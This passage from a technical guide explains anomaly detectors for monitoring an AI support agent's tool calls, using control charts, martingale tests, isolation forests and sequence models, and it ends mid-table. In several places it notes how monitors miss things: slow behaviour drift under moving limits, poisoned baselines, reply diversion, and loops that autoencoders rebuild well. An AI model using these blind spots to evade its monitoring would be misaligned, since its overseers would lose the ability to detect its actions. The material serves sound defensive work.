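An agent's behaviour can change as it learns, even without a new release, so the operator may want the control limits to move too. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. At each step, they reduced the agents' answers to one number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. Limits calculated from an early period caused repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Limits calculated from the latest 200 steps moved with the agents and avoided most of these alarms. But moving limits also adapt to harmful changes, so an attacker who changes an agent's behaviour slowly enough can escape detection.

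### How much data a baseline needs

Control charts need no examples of bad runs and require estimating only a mean and a standard deviation, so they need less data than most other methods. Still, a small baseline gives unreliable limits. With 30 runs, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 13%. If it is 13% too low, the three-sigma false-alarm rate triples to about 0.9%. A CUSUM is also sensitive to errors in the mean, because the same error enters the sum at every step. If the estimated mean is off by a quarter of a standard deviation (only half a call for the support agent), the average interval between false alarms falls from 465 runs to 139.

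A baseline can also be too uniform. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested a monitor that records the range of many statistics during normal episodes and raises an alarm when a program leaves those ranges. On the video game Seaquest, it raised false alarms on 9% of unchanged episodes with five reference episodes, 6% with ten and 3% with twenty. The choice of episodes mattered as much as the number. In a task about adjusting a computing service's capacity, the false-alarm rate was 1% with ten episodes that covered the range of normal outcomes, but 18% with ten that resembled one another. An operator who builds the support agent's baseline from one quiet afternoon would probably also get frequent false alarms.

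Like a control chart, that monitor reacts to harmless changes. Using only its statistics on behaviour, it raised an alarm in 94% of cases where a change made the program fail, but also in 71% of cases where the program still worked. When it tracked only the program's success count, the figures were 65% and 10%. An operator who can measure whether tickets were resolved should therefore chart that as well as the number of calls.

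### Checking a rate after every run

Operators also track rates, such as the share of runs that a detector flags. Suppose the normal rate is 1% and the operator wants to know whether it has risen. An exact binomial test gives the probability of seeing at least this many flagged runs if the true rate is still 1%. If that probability is below 5%, the operator raises an alarm. The test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. If the operator repeats it after every run, the total probability of a false alarm keeps growing, because each repeat can produce one.

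A martingale test allows the operator to check as often as they like. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and repeatedly bets that the rate is above normal. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, use such a test to decide when to interrupt an agent partway through a run. After t observations, the gambler has

Eₜ = ∏ₛ₌₁ᵗ exp(λXₛ) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ))

Here Xₛ is 1 if observation s is flagged and 0 otherwise, p₀ is the normal rate, and λ > 0 sets the size of the bets (unrelated to the weight in the EWMA). The denominator makes the bets fair, so if the true rate is p₀, the gambler's expected money after the next bet equals what they have now. A process with this property is called a martingale. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α at this rate is at most α. An operator who raises an alarm when the money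 reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. An ordinary control chart will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually, and its average run length measures only how long this takes on average.

For a normal rate of 1%, setting exp(λ) = 2 multiplies the money by about 1.98 after each flagged run and by 0.99 after each unflagged one. If the rate doubles to 2%, the money typically takes about 770 runs to reach 20. The support agent makes that many runs in less than two hours, but an agent that makes ten runs a day could take months.

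The developer of agentnorm compared these approaches by simulating 20,000 healthy streams for each rule. Each stream had 10,000 runs with a constant 1% rate of flagged runs, and each test used a 5% significance level.

| Rule | Healthy streams with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| One exact test, at run 10,000 | 4.3% |
| Exact test after every run | 34.9% |
| Exact test after every run, starting after run 100 | 29.8% |
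| Test with a normal approximation after every run, starting after run 30 | 44.2% |
| agentnorm's martingale rule | 3.1% |

The developer has an interest in making its own product look good, but its exact calculation gives almost the same results: 34.4% for repeated exact tests and 3.1% for the martingale rule. Waiting for the first 100 runs before testing helped only a little.

The martingale rule takes longer than repeated exact tests to detect real changes. When the rate doubled to 2% after 100 healthy runs, its median delay was 879 runs, compared with 350 for the exact tests. When the change came after 5,000 healthy runs, the delays were 2,724 and 1,553 runs, respectively. A long healthy period slows the martingale because the gambler tends to lose money during it and then has to win it back. Repeated exact tests are faster partly because they raise alarms readily, even on healthy streams.

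The guarantee holds only if the chance of a flagged run never exceeds p₀, whatever happened in earlier runs. If a database fault makes flagged runs cluster, this condition fails during the fault, even if the long-run rate is still 1%. The martingale corrects for repeated checks but not for correlated runs.

### Tests on agents' runs

Control charts seem well suited to monitoring tool-call counts across an agent's runs, but no preprint appears to have tested a Shewhart chart on them. The closest experiments apply a CUSUM to the steps within a single run.

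Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) did this in *CURA* for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent attempted 361 tasks, failed 71 and claimed success in 64 of those failures. At each step, the monitor combined six signals, including the number of output tokens, how surprising the next screen was, and phrases such as "not working" in the agent's reasoning. It standardised the signals, added them up and fed the total into a CUSUM with k = 0.5. Kumar and colleagues set the alarm limit using only successful runs. They compared the monitor with a CUSUM on output tokens alone and with a fixed limit on the number of steps, which is the closest equivalent to the support agent's 12-call limit.

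| Permitted false-positive rate | Failures caught by CUSUM on six signals | By CUSUM on tokens | By limit on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

All three methods stayed within the permitted false-alarm rates. The six signals helped when the operator could accept more false alarms, but counting tokens did slightly better at the strictest setting. There were only 71 failures, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. At the 10% setting, the six-signal monitor had a false-positive rate of 5.6% on runs held out from fitting. Its precision would be about 64% at the test's failure rate of one in five, but only about 7% if 1% of runs failed. It did best on long, unproductive runs but missed every failure in the media-player and document tasks, where the agent typically stopped early and confidently claimed success.

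A CUSUM needs several bad steps to build up evidence, and many runs end before it can. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a CUSUM on the prediction errors of a small neural network with a detector with no memory. The CUSUM's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the run ended within three steps of the fault, and 40 points higher when nine or more steps remained. The support agent's runs average six calls, so a CUSUM applied within a run would have little time to work.

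In both studies, a threshold set for one model failed on another. Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs of one language model and used it on another with matched tasks and tools. It raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885. In Kumar and colleagues' study, changing the model that plans the agent's work tripled the false-alarm rate. An operator should therefore treat a new model as a new process and collect a fresh baseline for it.

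### The four test runs

LOOP is easy to detect because its 40 calls are far above the limit of 12. It also adds 16.5 to the CUSUM in one step, so the operator has to reset the sum after the alarm. Otherwise, the sum would take about 23 average runs to fall back to 5.

NEW TOOL looks normal on a chart of calls per run. It stands out on a chart of calls to export_all, where the baseline mean and standard deviation are both zero, so any call is outside the limits. That chart does the same job as a list of permitted tools.

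ORDER has the usual counts, so no chart of counts will detect it. The operator could chart the share of unfamiliar triples in each run, but detection would then depend on the list of triples, with the chart only setting the threshold.

A control chart also misses a single RECIPIENT run, but it can detect many together if the log includes addresses. If 1% of replies normally go to addresses that don't match the ticket, the support agent sends about 100 of these a day, with a standard deviation of about 10. A three-sigma chart would raise an alarm above 130. It would probably catch an attack that diverted 100 extra replies a day but would almost certainly miss one that diverted five.

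Separate charts also miss runs whose values are each within limits but unusual in combination, such as nine calls in five seconds. Adding more charts mainly adds false alarms. Ten independent charts, each with a 0.27% false alarm rate, would flag about 2.7% of benign runs, or roughly 270 a day for the support agent.

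## Isolation forests

An isolation forest uses many features of a run at once, so it may catch a run of nine calls in five seconds that separate control charts for call count and duration would miss. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, proposed it as an alternative to describing normal data and flagging whatever doesn't fit. Their method repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each point from the rest. Anomalies are rare and differ from the other points, so they usually need fewer splits.

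### Counting splits

The algorithm takes each run as a row of numbers and works as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of baseline runs, typically 256, without replacement.
2. Pick a feature at random, then a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum in the subsample. Runs at or below the value go left and the rest go right.
3. Split each group again in the same way until every run is alone, the runs left in a group are identical, or the tree reaches a depth limit (eight levels for 256 runs).
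4. Build more trees from fresh subsamples. The usual number is 100, according to *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (2021).
5. To score a run, send it down every tree and average the number of splits it passes through.

Suppose a tree has only one feature, calls per run, and six runs with 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 40 calls. The first split falls somewhere between 4 and 40. It has a 32/36 chance, or 89%, of landing between 8 and 40, which isolates the longest run immediately. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the expected number of splits for any point xᵢ in a sorted list of n values:

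E[h(xᵢ)] = Σⱼ₌₂ⁱ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) + Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ⁿ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The first sum counts splits below the point and the second counts splits above it. The formula gives 1.12 splits for the run with 40 calls and 3.94 for the run with 6.

Larger samples need more splits, so the anomaly score divides by a typical depth c(n):

s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, or roughly ln(i) + 0.577. For a subsample of 256 runs, H(255) is about 6.12, so c(256) is about 10.25. A run with a mean depth of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.25), or about 0.76, and one with a mean depth of 10.25 scores 0.5. If the depth limit stops a tree while m training runs still share a group, the algorithm adds c(m) to the number of splits. A run that reaches level eight and lands in a group of ten counts as 8 + 3.86, or about 11.9 splits.

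The score ranks runs, and a separate cut-off determines which ones to flag. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the `contamination` setting fixes this cut-off. Raising `contamination` from 1% to 5% makes the detector flag more runs but doesn't change the trees or the scores.

### How many trees and how many runs

More trees make the score steadier. If a run's depth varies between trees with a standard deviation of 2.5 splits, its average over 100 trees has a standard error of 0.25 splits, which changes a score near 0.5 by less than 0.01. MATLAB uses 100 trees by default because average depths usually settle well before that. Zheng and colleagues proved that the average converges, but their bound is very conservative. With 256 runs per tree, it requires about 121,000 trees to guarantee an error below one split with 95% probability.

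Using more runs per tree can make detection worse because similar anomalies can hide one another, an effect called masking. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that the method is effective at finding geometrically isolated points. Anomalies, however, often come in groups. Suppose the support agent's baseline has 10,000 runs, including 100 similar loops of about 40 calls each. One split may separate all the loops from the benign runs, but a tree built from the whole baseline needs about 8.4 more splits to separate one loop from the others. Since c(10,000) is about 17.6, the loop scores only 0.69. A subsample of 256 runs typically contains two or three of the loops, which raises the score to between 0.83 and 0.87.

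Swamping is the opposite error, in which benign runs get high scores because they lie close to anomalies. Smaller subsamples help with this too, because they leave wider gaps between benign and anomalous runs.

### Values outside the baseline

An isolation forest only splits within the range of its training data. If it is trained on the six runs above without the 40-call run, its trees never split above 8 calls. A new run with 40 calls then follows the same path as the run with 8, and both score 0.57. The 40-call run scored 0.77 when it was in the training data. A run with 400 calls would also score 0.57, whereas a control chart would show it much farther from the mean than a run with 40.

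Leaving a few anomalies in the baseline doesn't solve this, because a subsample of 256 from 10,000 runs has only a 2.6% chance of including any particular run. *Anomaly Detection Forest* (Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam, 2020) points out that an isolation forest can't distinguish a new anomaly from an uncommon benign run that is extreme in the same direction. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch the anomaly will also flag the benign run.

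The problem is worse for a feature that has the same value in every training run, because the forest has no range to split and so ignores the feature. Sternby and colleagues built a forest that also places splits outside the training range and compared it with a standard isolation forest on 14 public data sets. They trained both only on normal examples. On heart-monitoring records, adding 11 yes/no features lowered the isolation forest's AUROC from 0.937 to 0.888 but raised their method's from 0.972 to 0.998. On thyroid records, adding 15 such features made both methods worse. Their method did worse than the isolation forest on diabetes and breast-cancer data.

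*Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang et al., 2024) describes iNNE, which uses spheres instead of trees. It draws a sphere around each run in a subsample, extending to that run's nearest neighbour, and gives the maximum anomaly score to any new run outside all the spheres. A run with 40 calls would fall outside them if the longest benign run had 8.

### Unusual combinations and slanted splits

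A run of nine calls in five seconds is hard for a standard isolation forest to detect. Suppose simple questions take about three calls and five seconds, while refunds take about nine calls and a minute. A split on calls groups the odd run with the refunds, and a split on time groups it with the simple questions. If the training data contain no such run, later splits fall among the ordinary runs in that group, and the odd run may end up as deep in the tree as they do.

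An isolation forest can give normal-looking scores to regions that contain no data. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) traces this to the direction of the splits. Each split uses one feature, so on a plot of two features every dividing line is horizontal or vertical. With clusters at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the lines also cross near (0, 0) and (10, 10) and create "ghost" clusters there.

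Their extended isolation forest tilts the lines. At each split, it draws a random direction **n** and a random point **p** within the range of the data, and sends a run **x** left if

(**x** − **p**) · **n** ≤ 0

Hariri and colleagues trained the standard and extended forests on 2,000 normal points from the two clusters, then scored 200 anomalies. The AUROC was 0.869 for the standard forest and 0.999 for the extended one. The area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to false alerts among the highest scores, rose from 0.303 to 0.997. The researchers designed this example to expose the flaw, and gains were smaller on four benchmark sets of real data, including mammography and satellite images, where the AUROC rose by 0.003 to 0.064.

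Tilting the splits makes the units matter. In a standard forest, measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds changes nothing, because the split is still equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. A tilted split adds the features together, so a feature with large values can dominate the sum unless the operator rescales it. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) uses this dependence on direction to make splits cut across some features more often than others. An operator could use this to give more weight to the addresses of replies than to the number of searches.

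Tilted splits don't help with an odd value in the middle of a single feature. Among seven runs with 4, 5, 6, 9, 12, 13 and 14 calls, the run with 9 is the farthest from its neighbours, but isolating it takes a split on each side. By the formula from Zheng and colleagues, it needs 2.90 splits on average, compared with 2.69 for the run with 4, so the forest ranks the ordinary short run as more unusual. A detector based on distance to the nearest neighbours would pick the run with 9. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness more generally, but also found that the isolation forest adapts better to its settings than nearest-neighbour methods do.

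### Training data and the choice of features

An isolation forest needs no labels, unlike a random forest, a classifier that chooses each split to separate labelled classes. A few thousand baseline runs are enough data, because they provide plenty of different subsamples of 256. With only 256 runs, every tree would use the same ones. With 100 trees of eight levels, scoring a run takes at most 800 comparisons, so a day of the support agent's traffic takes at most about 8 million, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

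The baseline still goes out of date. Cao and colleagues describe a version for continuous data, iForestASD, that updates the forest when the share of flagged observations passes a limit. This would help after a new release of the agent, but a wave of attacks could also trigger an update and become part of the baseline.

Choosing the features takes more thought than running the algorithm. Each split picks a feature at random, so irrelevant ones waste splits. If only one of 50 features is informative, there is an 85% chance that eight splits in a row will miss it. The forest also can't detect anomalies that show up only in a feature that was left out. With tool counts alone, for example, two runs that make the same calls in a different order get the same score.

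Embeddings let the forest use the text of each step, but a run has many steps and the forest needs one row. A common shortcut is to average the step embeddings:

v̄ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ)/m

Averaging the step embeddings in a run discards their order and dilutes a single bad step. In a run of m steps, moving one embedding by a distance d moves the average by only d/m. Averages of benign steps vary less than single steps do, which partly offsets this. If the steps vary independently, a step that is six standard deviations from normal moves the average by 6/√m of the average's own standard deviations. That is about 2.4 in a run of 6 steps, but only 0.95 in a run of 40, where ordinary variation would hide it.

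Scoring each step separately avoids the dilution but gives every benign run more chances to raise a false alarm. Another option is to join the step embeddings end to end. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) did this with industrial sensor readings in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*. They passed fixed-length windows of readings through a language model, joined the resulting vectors in order and compressed them before fitting an isolation forest. Agents' runs vary in length, so an operator would have to cut or pad them first. The rows also get long, because six steps with 384 numbers each make a row of 2,304.

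### The support agent's feature vector

The support agent's operator could describe each run with eight features. The table shows possible values for a typical run and the four test runs.

| Feature | Typical | LOOP | NEW TOOL | ORDER | RECIPIENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to search_tickets | 2 | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Calls to read_ticket | 2 | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Calls to draft_reply | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
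| Calls to send_reply | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls to any other tool | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seconds taken | 30 | 200 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Steps from first read to first send | 4 | 38 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Reply address differs from ticket (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

LOOP should score high because four of its features are extreme. The longest benign run in a subsample may match it on one of them after a few splits, but few benign runs are near the top on all four.

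NEW TOOL gets the same score as the typical run because the column for unknown tools is zero throughout the baseline, so no tree splits on it. An extended forest can use the column because its tilted splits use a weighted sum of all the features, but one extra call may have little effect on that sum compared with a difference of 20 seconds.

RECIPIENT stands out only in the last column. If 1% of benign replies also go to a different address, a subsample contains two or three of them, which is enough for a tree to split on that column. But at most seven of the eight columns vary, so the first split has about a one-in-seven chance of using the last one. Later splits may separate RECIPIENT from the benign mismatches, after which the column no longer varies within RECIPIENT's group and can't be used for a split. Even when a tree does split on the column, RECIPIENT scores no higher than an otherwise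 identical benign run whose customer asked for a reply at another address.

Only the column for steps between reading and sending distinguishes ORDER from the typical run. ORDER's value of −1 is lower than any in the baseline, so the forest treats it like the benign run with the shortest gap. A yes/no column for "sent before reading" would fail because every baseline run has the value "no", and the forest cannot split on a column with only one value. The share of unfamiliar triples fails for the same reason if the operator calculates it on the runs that supplied the list of familiar ones, since the share is then always zero. The operator can avoid this by building the list from half the baseline and calculating the share on the other half, where some values will be above zero.

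## Models that predict or reconstruct the sequence of actions

An isolation forest detects ORDER only if the operator measures the steps between reading and sending. A sequence model processes the calls in order and learns from benign runs alone which calls usually follow which. Some sequence models are predictors, which estimate the probability of each call from the calls around it and flag improbable ones. Others are autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct a whole run, then flag it if the reconstruction is poor. Unlike a learned list, both types can give a rare call and an impossible one different scores.

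### LSTMs and Transformers

A recurrent neural network, such as the gated recurrent unit that Abbasi and colleagues used, passes a vector of numbers, called its state, from each step of a sequence to the next. In a simple recurrent network, the influence of early items fades quickly. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduces this problem by adding a separate memory. In its usual form, the memory changes at each step as follows:

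cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ

Here cₜ₋₁ is the old memory and c̃ₜ is new content computed from the latest call. The gates fₜ and iₜ, which range from 0 to 1, set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. If a memory entry records that the agent has read the ticket, an fₜ near 1 preserves that entry through later searches. A third gate controls how much of the memory reaches the output.

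A Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has no running memory. It compares the calls with one another directly:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each call. The dot product of one call's query with another call's key measures how relevant the second call is to the first. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key, keeps the products from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scaled products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the call's new vector is the weighted average of the values. For example, scaled products of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A weighted average ignores order, so before these steps the network adds a vector to each call that encodes its position.

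An LSTM has to carry information about an early call through every later step, while a Transformer can use that call directly. A Transformer can be set up to predict the next call from the earlier ones, just as a language model predicts the next word, or to fill in a missing call from the calls on both sides.

### DeepLog: predicting the next event

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) treats a computer's log as text in which each type of message is a word. A parser first replaces the variable parts of each message with asterisks, so "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes the log key "Took * seconds to build instance". In an agent's trace, the tool's name corresponds to the log key and the arguments to the variable parts.

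An LSTM reads the last h keys and gives a probability for each key that could come next. With h = 3, the support agent's typical run provides three training examples:

- search, read, search → read
- read, search, read → draft
- search, read, draft → send

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σₜ ln P(mₜ | mₜ₋ₕ, …, mₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is the key that actually occurred at position t. The loss is zero if the model gave a probability of 1 to everything that happened, and it rises steeply as those probabilities approach zero.

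DeepLog's default window of ten keys is too long for the support agent, whose typical run has only six calls. Even with h = 3, the model doesn't score the first three calls, which include the premature send_reply in ORDER. The operator can add blank symbols before the first call so that the model scores every call, and an end symbol after the last call so that it can flag runs that stop too early.

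DeepLog ranks the possible next keys by probability and accepts the actual key if it is among the top g. In a distributed file system log with 29 keys, the actual key ranked first for 88.9% of normal entries and in the top five for 99.8%. DeepLog flags a whole session if any entry's key falls outside the top g, and sessions in this log average about 19 entries. With g = 5, about 3.7% of normal sessions would raise a false alarm if the misses were independent.

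The default of g = 9 is too high for many agents. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) found that the agents it studied used between 6 and 42 distinct actions. With g = 9, the detector would accept any of the support agent's four tools at every point in a run. Du and colleagues suggest setting g to the largest number of branches at any point in the normal workflow. After read_ticket, the support agent may search again, read another ticket or draft a reply, so g would be 3. The detector could then flag only one of the four familiar tools at each step.

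A fixed g is also too loose at some steps and too strict at others. If send_reply follows draft_reply 98% of the time, g = 2 also accepts the second most likely call, even if its probability is 1%. Where ten tools are equally likely, g = 5 flags half of the normal calls. An operator can avoid both problems by setting a threshold on each call's probability instead.

An LSTM may not be necessary. Du and colleagues tested a plain table of how often each key followed each recent history. The table did nearly as well as the LSTM when the history was one key long, but much worse with longer histories, while the LSTM's results stayed stable. Long histories rarely repeat exactly, which is also why longer windows raise more false alarms in learned lists. For an agent with four tools and short runs, the table is a sensible first choice.

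### Predicting arguments and times

DeepLog trains a separate LSTM for each log key to predict the values in the message and the time since the previous entry. It standardises the values and minimises the mean squared error

E = (1/n) Σⱼ (vⱼ − v̂ⱼ)²

where v is the vector of n actual values and v̂ is the prediction. Du and colleagues then fitted a normal distribution to the errors on held-out benign data and flagged errors outside a high confidence interval, such as 99%. To test this, they slowed the network at two points while a cloud system was creating virtual machines, and the detector flagged both slowdowns.

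For the support agent, this method could flag a search that asks for 5,000 tickets instead of 20. An e-mail address isn't naturally numerical, so the operator would have to convert it to a number, for example by recording whether it matches the ticket.

Arguments are much harder to predict than tool names. *SPORK* (2026), a study of how to make agents faster, forced an agent's language model to predict its next tool call almost as soon as its turn began. Across five benchmarks, the predicted tool name matched the model's later call 74.6% to 99.6% of the time, but the exact arguments matched only 7.6% to 83.9% of the time. A detector outside the agent would probably do worse, because it may not have the agent's full prompt. It therefore needs to measure how improbable the actual argument was, rather than treat every wrong prediction as an anomaly.

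### Maximum and mean scores

The usual measure of how improbable a call was is its surprisal:

sₜ = −ln P(mₜ | earlier calls)

Surprisal, the negative logarithm of a call's probability, is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A typical call with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.1 nats, while one with a probability of 0.002 has a surprisal of 6.2 nats.

Averaging surprisal over a run can hide a single very unlikely call. Suppose a run has 50 scored calls, 49 with a probability of 0.9 and one with a probability of 0.002. Its maximum surprisal is 6.2, compared with 0.1 for a run in which every call has a probability of 0.9. Its mean is (6.21 + 49 × 0.105)/50, or about 0.23. A benign run with 47 calls at 0.9 and three at 0.1 has a mean of 0.24 and a maximum of 2.3, so it ranks as more unusual than the first run by the mean but less unusual by the maximum.

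The same dilution can happen within a single step. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and *TRACER* (2026) notes that formatting and common function words can dominate a score that averages surprisal over all the tokens in a step. *TRACER* filters tokens before averaging.

Scoring a run by its maximum makes long benign runs more likely to be flagged, because they have more chances to include a rare call. If each benign call has a 0.2% chance of scoring at least 6.2 nats, about 1.2% of six-call runs and 9.5% of 50-call runs will reach that level. The maximum also misses runs in which many calls are each slightly odd. A monitor can record both the maximum and the sum, but each needs its own threshold and adds false alarms.

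### LogBERT: recovering hidden events

*LogBERT* (Guo, Yuan and Wu, 2021) trains a Transformer to fill in missing log keys using the keys on both sides. If the support agent's trace reads search, [hidden], draft, send, the hidden call is very likely read_ticket. A model given only the first search would predict the hidden call less reliably, because the agent might search again.

During training, LogBERT replaces a random share of the keys in each sequence with a mask symbol and minimises

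L_mask = −(1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ ln P(kⱼᵢ | visible keys in sequence j)

where N is the number of sequences and kⱼᵢ is the i-th hidden key in sequence j. A second loss pulls normal sequences together:

L_sphere = (1/N) Σⱼ ‖vⱼ − c‖²

Here vⱼ is a vector representing all of sequence j, and c is the average of these vectors. The total loss is L_mask + αL_sphere, where α sets the weight of L_sphere.

The second loss is no use alone, since a network could minimise it by giving every sequence the same vector. When Guo and colleagues trained with only this loss, F1 on the file-system log was below 5%. The mask loss alone gave 78%, and the two together gave 82%. On two logs with much longer sequences, adding the second loss raised F1 by about one point or less. Guo and colleagues attribute the larger gain on the file-system log to its short sequences, which have few keys to hide. If so, the second loss could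 be useful for the support agent's short runs.

To check a new sequence, LogBERT again hides a random share of the keys and tests whether each hidden key is among the top g predictions. It flags the sequence if more than r keys fail. Both the random hiding and the threshold r can cause it to miss anomalies in short runs. If the detector hides two of six calls, it has a one-in-three chance of hiding a particular odd call. An odd call that stays visible can affect the score only by making the hidden calls harder to predict. If r is above zero, a single failure is also not enough to flag the sequence. An operator could instead hide each call in turn and take the maximum surprisal. This tests every call but needs six passes for a six-call run.

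Hiding too many keys can leave the model too little context to predict them. On a supercomputer's log, Guo and colleagues found that F1 rose slightly as the share of hidden keys grew from 10% to 50%, then fell at higher shares.

LogBERT, like DeepLog's main model, takes only log keys as input. *LAnoBERT* (2021) instead applies a masked language model to the raw text of log messages, keeping words that a parser would remove. The same approach would let a detector use the arguments in an agent's tool calls.

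### The LSTM encoder–decoder

Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection*, built their autoencoder for machine sensors, but an operator can give it any sequence of vectors, such as the embeddings of an agent's steps. One LSTM, the encoder, reads the sequence and ends with a state of fixed size. A second LSTM, the decoder, starts from that state and rebuilds the sequence in reverse order. Training minimises the total squared difference between the input x and its reconstruction x′ over the normal sequences:

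L = Σ_X Σᵢ ‖x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x′⁽ⁱ⁾‖²

The outer sum runs over the training sequences X and the inner sum over the points in each. The method relies on the idea that a network trained to rebuild normal sequences will do worse on abnormal ones. For each point, it computes the absolute error e⁽ⁱ⁾ = |x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x′⁽ⁱ⁾| and then the anomaly score

a⁽ⁱ⁾ = (e⁽ⁱ⁾ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e⁽ⁱ⁾ − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the errors on held-out normal data. With one variable, the score is the squared number of standard deviations from the typical error. If benign errors average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an error of 0.30 scores 16. A perfect reconstruction scores 4, the same as an error of 0.20, because the formula penalises errors that are unusually small as well as large.

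When the inputs are embeddings with 384 numbers per step, the covariance matrix has 73,920 separate entries to estimate. An operator with a small baseline should compress the embeddings first or use plain squared error.

When Malhotra and colleagues had labelled anomalies, they chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, with more weight on precision. For a heart recording with only one anomaly, they set the threshold at the mean score on normal data plus one standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this flags about 12% of normal points.

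They also compared the autoencoder with an LSTM predictor. The predictor did better on three predictable data sets but failed on an engine with a control setting that changed often and unpredictably, where its precision was 0.03 and its recall 0.07, compared with 0.96 and 0.18 for the autoencoder. Recall was low partly because they labelled every point in an abnormal window as anomalous. The autoencoder has an advantage on this kind of data because its input includes the values it reconstructs, so it doesn't have to predict them. This could also help with the arguments in agents' tool calls, since a detector can't predict which ticket a customer will ask about.

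### Anomalies that an autoencoder rebuilds well

Autoencoders can also rebuild some anomalies almost perfectly. Suppose every benign run has as many reads as searches, and an autoencoder without LSTM layers compresses these two counts into one number. Benign runs such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on a diagonal line, and the autoencoder learns to rebuild points on it. LOOP, with 19 searches and 19 reads, lies on the same line, so its reconstruction error can be zero. The autoencoder rebuilds a run with two searches and four reads as (3, 3), a mean squared error of 1, so it ranks this slightly unbalanced run as more unusual than LOOP.

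In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct anomalies well at any distance from the training data. They also found this in experiments with non-linear autoencoders on tabular and image data. They didn't test LSTM autoencoders, so how often it happens with agents' runs is unknown. It could plausibly happen when an agent is stuck in a loop, because repetitive actions are easy to compress.

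A related failure occurs when the compressed version is too large. The network can then learn to copy any input, and *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) points out that such a network can't detect anomalies. Making the compressed version smaller can prevent copying, but Bouman and Heskes found that the network could still accurately reconstruct anomalies far from the training data.

An encoder that compresses every run into a summary of 128 numbers loses much more detail from a 40-step run than from a six-step one. A valid 40-step run may then have a high reconstruction error just because it is long. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports this problem for ag
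runs of more than ten steps. An operator can set separate thresholds for short and long runs, but may have few long benign runs from which to set the second.

### Rare calls, unknown tools and bad training runs

Predictors can raise false alarms on behaviour that is legitimate but rare. Suppose the support agent usually drafts a reply after reading a ticket, but sends a saved reply instead in one of every 500 calls that follow read_ticket. A perfectly accurate predictor gives this call a probability of 0.002, which is a surprisal of 6.2 nats. If each of the 9,900 daily benign runs reads one ticket, a threshold of 6 nats raises about 20 false alarms a day from this path alone. More data won't help, because the predicted probability is already correct. A learned list, by contrast, accepts the path permanently after one occurrence.

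A model can assign a probability to an unknown tool only if it reserves an output for it. One shared symbol can stand for all unknown tools, but it never occurs in the benign baseline, so the model learns to give it a probability near zero. Every call to a newly approved tool then raises an alert, as it would with a list of permitted tools. In a test reported in *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), giving agents a new tool raised the false-positive rate of LSTM autoencoders from 25% to 89%. Predictions that follow the shared symbol are also unreliable, because the network has never learned what usually comes after it.

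Bad runs in the training data make similar runs look normal. If export_all follows draft_reply in 1% of baseline runs because of an undetected attack, the model learns a probability of about 0.01. The next such call then scores only 4.6 nats, less than the legitimate saved reply. DeepLog's rule with g = 2 raises no alert for it if send_reply accounts for the other 99%. Autoencoders have the same weakness. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders fairly easily learned to reconstruct anomalies present in their training data.

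### Training data, retraining and early warning

The original tests used a few thousand normal sequences for the log models and far fewer for the sensor model.

| | DeepLog | LogBERT | LSTM encoder–decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
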